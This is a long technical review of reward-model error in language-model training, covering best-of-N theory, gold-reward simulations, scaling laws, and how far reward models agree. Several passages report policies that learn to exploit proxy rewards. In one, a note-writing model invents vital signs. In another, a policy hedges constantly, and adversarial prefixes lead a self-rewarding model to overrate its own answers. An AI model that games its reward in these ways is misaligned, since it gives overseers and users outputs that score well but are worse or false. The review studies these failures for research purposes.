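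*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, as N grows, true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem needs a further condition, that average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. With that condition, a developer could raise N until true reward stopped improving and be sure of having found the peak. Suppose instead that true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average true reward under best-of-N is then 0.10 at N = 1, 0.11 at N = 2, 0.02 at N = 20 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice.

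### When the best reward model depends on the sample

Two reward models can disagree even when each is the best possible fit to unlimited, honest comparisons from the same people. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens whenever people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, because the best-fitting scores then depend on which responses the developer sampled for comparison.

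The proof sets the derivative of the training loss to zero. This shows that, for each response, the fitted model reproduces the average rate at which people prefer that response to a random one from the sample. If the formula can't match every individual pair, the model still matches these averages but gets some pairs wrong. A different sample has different averages, which require different scores.

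For example, suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three figures.

| Make-up of the sample | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% A, 45% B, 10% C | 53% | 52% | A, by 0.06 |
| One third each | 55% | 62% | B, by 0.29 |

When C is common, B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The second reward model therefore predicts that people prefer B to A 57% of the time, although the same people prefer A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that, with equal sampling, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average success in head-to-head contests. Under this rule, adding or removing a weak candidate can change the winner.

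Released reward models can therefore disagree even if their builders made no mistakes, because the builders collected comparisons of different models' responses. A reward model can also go out of date during training. As the policy stops producing C, the scores that best fitted the old mixture of responses no longer best fit the new one. Munos and colleagues recommend a preference model that reads both responses and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent all three percentages in the example, so its ideal prediction for a pair does not depend on how often the pair appeared in training.

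### Accurate but slow to teach

Most training runs stop after a few passes over the prompts, before the policy reaches the optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast true reward rises during training. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the updates are tiny, even if it ranks those responses perfectly.

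Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the starting policy's responses, averaged across prompts. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not limit V.

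To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. ArmoRM, a released reward model, served as the true reward. Five reward models learned from ArmoRM's labels on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between the scores. They first put all the scores on a common scale, because doubling scores would quadruple their variance without adding information.

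| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker with small gaps raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect proxies raised it more than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative sign is largely due to including the deliberately compressed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

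Higher reward variance helps mainly in short runs. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less divergence from the starting policy. In best-of-N sampling, variance does not matter because only the order of the scores affects the choice, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

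The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single reward model is best for training every policy. Razin and colleagues confirmed this by training several Pythia and Llama policies with four released reward models. The reward model that gave the highest true reward differed between policies. High variance alone also didn't ensure a large rise in true reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most, but it was too inaccurate for true reward to rise as much.

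Some errors can speed up training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a policy that often gives a mediocre response and rarely gives an excellent one. Rewarding the mediocre response accurately can keep the policy on it for an arbitrarily long time, while a proxy that wrongly scores it low moves the policy towards the excellent one. They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. A measure of accuracy that ignores errors that should be harmless in training usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

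### What a practitioner can measure

Without any human labels, a developer can still measure the KL divergence from the starting model and the variance of the proxy's scores. Low variance is a useful warning of slow training. Divergence is a weaker guide to error. Wahi notes that if the proxy's error lies within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M × √(KL/2). When both rewards run from 0 to 1, M could be as large as 2, so at a divergence of 0.5 the limit is 1, the largest average error possible. The error also depends on which responses the policy moves toward or away from. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy at a divergence of 0.28 has less average error than the starting model because it moved away from the response that the proxy overrates, while a policy at 0.013 has more.

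A modest number of human ratings on base responses would show whether training on a proxy initially raises true reward. For small β, the gain in true reward is about β times the covariance between proxy score and true reward over those responses. In the five-response example, this covariance is 0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B, so the test would reject B. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) similarly uses repeated human ratings to predict the gain from a given proxy at small divergences.

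Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using their covariance formula to compare reward models at any β before training. Their estimates of reward gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but needed more when the penalty was weak. Scoring that many samples takes little effort if another reward model supplies the "true" scores, but much more if people do. Responses from the base model also contain little information about rare faults. A sample of 100 from the five-response model has a 61% chance of missing e, the response that ruins proxy A.

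When training is heavier, the coverage factor is a reason to label responses that the trained policy might produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues do this with "envelope sampling", which starts from a policy optimised for the current judge and gives extra weight to its rarer responses. In the trivia experiment, correcting the judge with 256 labels on base responses left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to answers that were already correct. With 256 envelope labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%, below the original model's 3.1%.

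They also tried the method on clinical notes, where the judge rewarded documented vital signs and so overrated notes that invented them. An AI model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the note-writing model then trained on the revised judge. When the eight notes came from the base model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. With eight envelope notes, the share fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658. GPT-5.6 Terra rated quality instead of physicians, so the experiment shows that the method can bring a judge closer to a stronger model. The theory behind the envelope also assumes that the judge is already close to the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer typically cannot verify this.

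## Simulations in which a reward model stands in for people

The theory so far treats the true reward of every response as known. Nobody has human judgements of every response a model might write, so researchers who want to measure proxy error in real language models usually simulate those judgements. They treat one reward model's scores as the true rewards, then choose or train a policy with a different reward model and measure how the true rewards change.

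### The gold-reward design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in 2022. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses in place of human raters, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

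The gold reward typically rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between proxies. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under best-of-N, the divergence is about log N − (N − 1)/N. A curve that peaked at N = 60 would still have 83% of its peak gain at N = 1,280 and would not return to zero until N was about 690,000, so a developer who sampled somewhat too many responses would lose little of the gain.

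Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-N sampling can. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models. In a summarisation task, a policy trained with Dr.GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reached its highest gold reward at a divergence of about 100, whereas best-of-N with N = 8,192 reaches a divergence of only 8. As training continued, the gold reward collapsed and the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing. On general instructions, a small Qwen policy beat human-written reference answers 38% of the time before this training and 27% after it.

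The design's great advantage is that researchers know the gold reward of every response, so they can measure regret directly and control the errors. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* to separate two ways wrong labels do harm. In self-rewarding training, a language model judges its own responses and trains on those judgments. Treating GPT-5's judgments as correct, they corrupted the model's first round of judgments until only 72% were correct. Over the next two rounds, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 percentage points when the updated model kept judging itself, but by only 0.1 points when a frozen copy of the original model was the judge. Most of the later damage therefore came from changes in the judge.

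The design can't show whether people resemble the gold model. A gold reward model usually gives the same response the same score every time, and it is often the same kind of network as the proxy, which may make it easier to imitate than people are. It may also share the proxy's faults. If both overrate long answers, the simulation counts long answers as good and shows no overoptimisation where human readers would find a lot.

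### How gold reward grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K. The gain in true reward is then at most

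σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The second term in the minimum comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data say nothing about the rest. The best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the logarithm of the amount of data limits the gain. A KL budget much larger than log(pM) gives the policy room to move but no information about where to go.

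Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from one language model. Then they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold reward each proxy could reach by best-of-N.

The curve a + b√(log M) fitted these peaks closely. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did about as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. The choice between these two curves makes little difference within the range tested. Half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would come by about 10,000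 comparisons on the √(log M) curve and 13,000 on the log M curve.

Two features of the experiment matter when planning a budget from this curve. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The measured benefit of more data therefore includes the benefit of more varied prompts. The researchers also used the gold reward to find the best N for each proxy. A developer without the gold reward could easily choose an N that is too small or too large, and would then get less than the curve shows.

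The law held when label noise reversed a third of the preferences and when the researchers replaced best-of-N with reweighting that approximates KL-regularised training. They did not train a policy or use human preferences.

### Does accuracy predict the outcome?

Most developers choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. Wen and colleagues tested how well that accuracy predicts the true reward a policy ends up with. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model once, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

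For each reward model they optimised a Llama policy in two ways, by best-of-N with N = 1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty. The outcome measure was

(gold reward using the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward using the gold model − starting gold reward).

A value of 1 means the proxy did as well as the gold model, and 0 means it brought no improvement. The paper calls this measure the normalised drop ratio, although a higher value means a smaller loss.

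| | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Spearman correlation is the correlation between two sets of ranks. The last row is the most relevant to picking a single reward model. It is the average, across gold models, of 1 divided by the outcome rank of the most accurate of the nine proxies. Always picking the proxy with the best outcome would score 1, and picking at random would score about 0.31. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide, but the most accurate reward model often doesn't give the best policy. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy also led to very different outcomes.

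The weaker result for PPO makes sense, because PPO moves the policy further from the responses on which accuracy was measured, and its speed also depends on reward variance. The exact figure is less certain. When Wen and colleagues later varied the KL penalty with the same reward models, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. The 0.48 should have matched the 0.61 in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 90 pairs also come from only ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent experiments.

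A reward model's accuracy predicted best-of-N outcomes better when it was measured on the same kind of prompt. For maths prompts, the outcome correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on maths and at no more than 0.34 with accuracy on chat, code or safety. A developer choosing a reward model to pick the best of many solutions to a maths problem should therefore look at its maths score instead of its overall average. The pattern did not hold for PPO, where accuracy on maths correlated at only 0.15 with the outcome on maths.

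Wen and colleagues also tried to improve the test set by using five responses per prompt instead of two and scoring all ten pairs among them. This raised accuracy's correlation with the outcome from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The best alternative to accuracy, the rank correlation ξ, reached 0.68 and 0.69. These gains are small, since the two-response figures varied by about 0.04 between randomly drawn test sets.

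For a fixed total number of responses, it was generally better to have more responses to fewer prompts. The result changed when the researchers instead fixed the number of noisy pairwise comparisons, which is closer to how developers pay human raters. Extra responses then still helped predict best-of-N outcomes, though the benefit soon shrank when there were few comparisons. They made little difference for PPO.

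Random label flips are a convenient but unrealistic source of error, because they don't teach a reward model to favour long answers or confident wording. Wen and colleagues also tested proxies of different sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and proxies trained on different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted best-of-N outcomes much less well among the proxies that differed in amount of training data, possibly because they were so alike. If so, this is the narrow-field problem again, with reward models as the candidates. In another test, Wen and colleagues used released reward models to pick the best of 32 responses and had GPT-4o grade the picks. More accurate reward models tended to pick better responses, but grades still differed noticeably between models with similar accuracy.

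### Proxies trained on other responses

In the experiments by Ono and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the proxies were trained on responses from the same model that they were later used to improve. A released reward model has usually been trained on other models' responses, so these simulations may overstate how well it would work.

*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a small judge trained on ratings from GPT, which served as the expert. One version learned from ratings of the policy's own responses, and the other from ratings of an existing set of human-written answers. The first generally led to a better policy, except under favourable conditions.

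The researchers give two reasons. The policy's responses to new prompts can be unlike any of the existing answers, so the judge has to extrapolate. Most of the existing answers were also good, so the judge had few examples of low ratings. After balancing the ratings, the researchers could use only 200 of about 3,000 examples, so a lack of data may explain part of the second judge's disadvantage.

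A judge trained on only about 1,700 expert ratings of the policy's own responses labelled 15,000 preference pairs, and DPO on those pairs improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by more than 1% on a chat benchmark and a knowledge test. Using the same ratings directly, without a judge, improved it by less than 0.1%. A team whose model writes in an unusual style may therefore do better with a small judge trained on that model's output than the benchmark scores of released reward models would suggest.

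### Would another oracle give the same answer?

Conclusions from a simulation are more useful if they don't depend on which reward model is treated as the truth (the gold model). Wen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they meet this condition. With the same policy and the same set of reward models, true reward hardly fell in the best-of-N curves when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but clearly declined when it was trained with 15% of labels flipped. Whether overoptimisation appeared therefore depended on the choice of gold model.

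The ranking of training methods may be more stable. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois and colleagues, 2023) trained and evaluated methods on simulated feedback from prompted language models and again on human feedback, and the two rankings matched. This is the most direct support for using simulations to choose a training method, but it covers only the methods tested. It doesn't show that a simulation can predict how much people will like the resulting models or choose between similar checkpoints.

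More recent comparisons mostly set one automatic evaluator against another. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, propose a training method that asks an oracle for labels only on prompts where an ensemble of small reward models disagrees. They compared it with three other methods, using Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a released reward model, both to label the training pairs and to score the trained policies. As a check, they also ranked the four methods by AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses with a fixed set of answers and a correction removes its preference for length. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings were:

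| Stage of training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| End | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

All nine correlations are positive, which is encouraging, but each covers only four methods. Two random rankings of four items would have a correlation of at least 0.40 more than a third of the time. The nine comparisons also reuse the same methods and training runs, so they aren't independent. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the prompts and opponents used rather than from the evaluators.

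At the end of training, the length correction alone changed the winner for two of the three policies. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, the COPO method led AERO 11.9% to 11.0% in uncorrected win rate, with responses about 9% longer. After the correction, AERO led 11.7% to 11.1%. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the SEA method led AERO 37.8% to 37.4% before the correction and trailed by 0.03 percentage points after it. All these gaps are small enough to be noise, so there is little sign that choosing either winner would have given a much worse policy.

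A third evaluator differed on a more important point, how much training improved the policy. On AlpacaEval, all four methods raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's corrected win rate from 29.7% to between 38.9% and 44.4%. On Arena-Hard, another set of prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and a correction for style, the untrained policy scored 17.0% and the four trained versions scored between 15.1% and 17.7%. A rank correlation between the four methods can't show this difference because it leaves out the starting policy.

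Zhu and colleagues compared oracles in a more controlled way. They devised short prefixes for training prompts that led a self-rewarding model to overrate its own responses, and they needed an oracle both to construct the prefixes and to evaluate the trained model. They tried all four combinations of GPT-5 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a much smaller safety model, in these two roles. The share of good answers was 90.1% after normal training. After training with the prefixes, it was between 50.5% and 51.5% in every combination, so switching the evaluator changed the result by at most one percentage point.

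This agreement is strong, but the test was easy. The oracles only had to label each answer safe or unsafe, and the effect was about 40 percentage points. Two oracles could agree on an effect that large and still disagree about which of two competent models writes better explanations. The experiment also covered only one attack, one model and one dataset.

Ono and colleagues also used two gold models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table shows how often the trained policies beat human-written summaries according to the gold model. SignCert-PO, the researchers' own method, gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model could move its score from above average to below average, or the reverse. UWO, BSPO and AdvPO are earlier methods for limiting overoptimisation.

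| Method | Pythia 1B, Skywork | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Skywork | Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4.1 Nano | Qwen2.5 3B, GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% |

BSPO beat Dr.GRPO on both policies that Skywork judged and lost to it on both that GPT-4.1 Nano judged. These results can't isolate the oracle's effect, because the policies changed too. The order of the five methods correlates at −0.10 between the two columns that Skywork judged and at 0.90 between the two Pythia columns, which had different oracles, so changing the policy can reorder the methods even when the oracle stays the same. On general instructions, BSPO was slightly ahead of Dr.GRPO under both oracles.

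A second reward model could score the trained policies' existing responses to test whether the scoring oracle affects the ranking. This would need no new training, but testing the effect of the labelling oracle would still require training new proxies and policies.

### One reward model for both labels and scores

In a gold-reward simulation, the same model has to supply the labels and score the result, because the simulation treats its scores as the truth. These scores can mislead a reader who takes them as evidence of what people would prefer, because the policy learns the gold model's mistakes along with its accurate judgements, and the evaluation rewards both.

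Suppose method A improves responses by 0.30 as judged by people, and gains a further 0.10 from features that only the gold model rewards. Method B improves them by 0.20 as judged by people, and gains a further 0.40 from the gold model's mistakes. The gold model scores B's gain at 0.60 and A's at 0.40, so B wins, although people would prefer A. This ranking correctly shows which method learns the gold model's preferences better, but it could be wrong as advice on which method to use with human feedback.

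The size of this effect depends on how much the methods differ in exploiting the gold model's mistakes, because an error they all share cancels out. A method that fits its labels unusually closely is the most likely to benefit unfairly. Singhal and colleagues found that versions of AERO that requested far fewer labels did as well as the standard version when scored by Skywork. One reached a 66.2% win rate over the starting policy after 10,400 labels, compared with about 64% after 27,000 for the standard version. Because Skywork had also supplied the labels, they say the saving still needs confirmation from an independent judge.

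Ono and colleagues also selected every method's hyperparameters by its win rate under the gold model. This is a fair way to compare methods at their best, but a developer with only the proxy could not have chosen settings this way, and would probably have got worse results from any method that is sensitive to its settings.

Using a different reward model for the final scores removes the direct overlap, but this helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

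## How far reward models agree on the same responses

Researchers can check whether two reward models make different mistakes by giving both the same responses and comparing the scores. A common measure is Kendall's tau. For two rankings without ties, it is the share of response pairs they order the same way minus the share they order differently. A tau of 0.5 therefore means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs. Unrelated rankings agree on about half the pairs, so their tau is near 0.

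### Rankings of things and concepts

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten released reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine of them ranked in the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. Each model scored more than 7,000 answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing, person or concept ever. The answers came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items taken from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons, which gave a human ranking of the same items.

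The mean tau between two reward models was 0.55, so two models typically ordered about 78% of pairs of responses the same way. The mean tau between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, which corresponds to agreement on about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

The models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people. If quality and error are normally distributed and the models' errors are independent, two reward models that each match the human ranking on 65% of pairs would agree with each other on only 56%. Most of the models' agreement beyond chance therefore seems to come from shared departures from the human ranking. For example, people ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, while the models ranked it 5,913th on average. People ranked "Black people" about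 203rd, compared with 6,591st for the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful responses caused this, because identity group names appear unusually often in the examples raters reject.

The tau of 0.55 is not a good estimate of how often two reward models would agree about ordinary chat responses, such as two drafts of a letter. The answers in this task averaged two words, whereas reward models are trained on full responses to requests, and the question has no correct answer. EloEverything's users also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some of the gap between models and people may come from these differences.

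### Ten responses to one prompt

A test in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to best-of-N sampling. Qwen3-8B wrote ten responses to each of 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. Three reward models then ranked each set of ten: UltraRM-13B, released in 2023, and two Skywork models, one based on Llama 3.1 and a newer one based on Qwen3.

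| Reward models | Pairs ordered differently | Same best response |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Two random rankings | 50% | 10% |

A developer who replaced UltraRM with Skywork-Qwen would return a different response to four prompts in five. The two Skywork models must also disagree with each other, because they order a pair differently whenever UltraRM agrees with only one of them. The table implies that they order at least 9.3% of pairs differently and choose different best responses for at least 16% of prompts.

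Average scores over many prompts were more stable across reward models. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of steering a language model's output with a reward model. When they steered with Skywork-Qwen, their own method had the highest average score according to both Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM, although these two reward models order 40% of pairs differently. Its lead according to UltraRM was small, with an average of −4.52 against −4.58 for the next method. Still, this agreement on the top method would be expected in theory from averaging over prompts.

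Agreement also depends on how different the responses are. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from a long list of explicit criteria, with a language model grading each response against them. They compared its rankings with those of five released reward models: three Skywork models of different sizes, the 27-billion-parameter QRM-Gemma-2, and an older, smaller model from OpenAssistant. On about 800 responses to 200 potentially harmful requests, one version of the new reward had Spearman correlations of 0.69 to 0.91 with the released models when the grader was Gemma 3 or Qwen3. The released models agreed with one another about as closely. With GPT-OSS as the grader, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.50.

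The high correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the researchers deliberately varied the responses. For each request, the reward models scored an outright refusal, a reply with the harmful details toned down, and two other replies that differed in safety. Most reward models can distinguish a refusal from usable instructions for causing harm. Ten samples from one language model are much more alike, so the theory of a narrow field predicts that reward models will agree less on them. The new reward also agreed less with the released models on political questions, feedback to users who had stated their own opinion, and job recommendations.

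### Reward models that differ only by chance

Reward models can disagree even when they have the same design and training data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B-it on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network, added nine more scoring layers beside the original, and trained all ten on the same data.

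The variance between the ten scores averaged more than 4 on the preferred responses in four RewardBench datasets. That is a standard deviation of about 2 points, and a 2-point change turns a tie into an 88% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied considerably from layer to layer, so the layers differed by more than a constant.

These variances don't show how often the layers would choose different responses. If one layer's scores were double another's, the variance could be large even though both would rank every pair the same way. Much of the variance may also be left over from the layers' random starting weights, because they trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate. With the network frozen, the training loss has essentially a single lowest point, so ten layers trained for long enough would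 end up with nearly the same scores.

A more lasting source of disagreement is the pretraining of the base model, before it sees any preference data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined this on summarisation and other tasks by varying the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. Some of its reward models shared a pretrained base and differed only in the seed used for preference training, while others had bases pretrained separately with different seeds. The reward models gave similar results on data like their training data but diverged on other data, including the outputs of policies trained with them. They diverged substantially more when their pretraining seeds differed.

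Many scoring rules fit the same human comparisons about equally well, and the comparisons do not determine which one a network learns. This is called underspecification. The rules give similar scores to responses like those that people compared, so a test on held-out comparisons won't reveal the difference. But they can give very different scores to the unusual responses that a policy produces after heavy training.

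Reward models that shared a pretrained base also shared errors. When one reward model picked the summary it scored highest from several, others with the same pretraining seed also overestimated that summary's true reward. A second reward model is therefore a better check on the first if it has a different base. Different bases also matter for ensembles, in which a developer combines the scores of several reward models.

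Christian and colleagues found that the base model had a smaller effect among released reward models. They had each of the ten models score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a similar question. Closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard was by far the best predictor of how much two models agreed. Having the same base model added a little, and together the two explained 80% of the variation in agreement. The exact contributions are uncertain because the ten models form only 45 overlapping pairs. The base may explain a difference between two models from one developer. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based one mostly to fragments of code.

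### Equally good responses

Some disagreement between reward models is harmless because neither response is better. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives clearly different scores to equally good responses. One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. The table gives the scores of two released reward models for seven names.

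| Answer | Won a 2019 title? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

The two reward models rank Cabal and Farah in opposite orders. Both answers are correct, because the two players won the men's doubles together, so this difference wouldn't hurt a developer who switched from one model to the other. The scores for Jack Sock matter more, because both models rank this wrong answer above at least one correct one.

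The two models also mostly agree on how to rank equally correct answers. The five correct names form ten pairs, and the models order nine of them the same way. Perhaps both give better-known players higher scores. In a related result, Christian and colleagues found that most of their ten models tended to score common words higher than rare ones.

To measure oversensitivity, Viswanathan and colleagues replaced accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response scores higher than a worse one by more than a set tolerance. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within that tolerance of each other. They tested four released reward models on the RewardBench 2 questions that have several correct answers, with the tolerance set at 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. Discriminative ability was between 93% and 99%, but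 specificity was only 35% to 45%. The test treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so it may understate specificity somewhat.

Oversensitivity can do harm in training, because a policy can learn whatever feature separates the scores, even one that would be harmless as a tie-breaker. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture of comparisons. In 80% of them, only the preferred response followed the instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct and the preferred one had more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on this reward model at first followed instructions better, but with further training it hedged constantly and followed them less well.

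To address this, they group responses whose scores are probably equivalent and give every response in a group the same reward. They estimate each score's uncertainty by running the reward model four times with a random 2% of its units switched off. Grouping raised specificity for all four reward models but reduced discriminative ability. For one of them, GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79% while discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%.

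They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with original and grouped rewards and compared the results on maths and instruction-following tests. Grouping clearly improved results in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. However, each figure averages only three runs, and those 14 include a case where one grouped run failed badly and pulled the average maths score down from 51.6 to 33.4.

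### When one response is clearly better

Ties cannot explain errors on pairs where people have established which response is better. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains such pairs for instruction-following. It has 842 instructions, each with about seven responses from a single language model, so that differences in writing style between models don't affect the comparison. Human annotators, or a program where one was available, checked every response against each requirement in the instruction.

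One response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. Two annotators reviewed each pair and kept it only if both agreed the order was correct, which removed 29% of the pairs. The table shows how well some of the reward models and general language models reproduced the remaining orderings.

| Model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted as a judge | 0.513 |
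| GPT-5-mini, prompted as a judge | 0.456 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.124 |
| RRM-32B | 0.072 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 0.020 |

The Skywork model in the table had the best overall average in Malik and colleagues' tests on RewardBench 2. Here its tau was 0.133, which means it ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly, and none of the eight dedicated reward models did better overall. When the requirements came from a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, its tau was 0.039, barely better than chance.

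Human annotators reached a tau of 0.755, but they had a checklist of the requirements, which made the task easier. The best language model with the same checklist, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.572 with the checklist and 0.513 without it, which suggests that part of the difficulty is finding the requirements in a long instruction.

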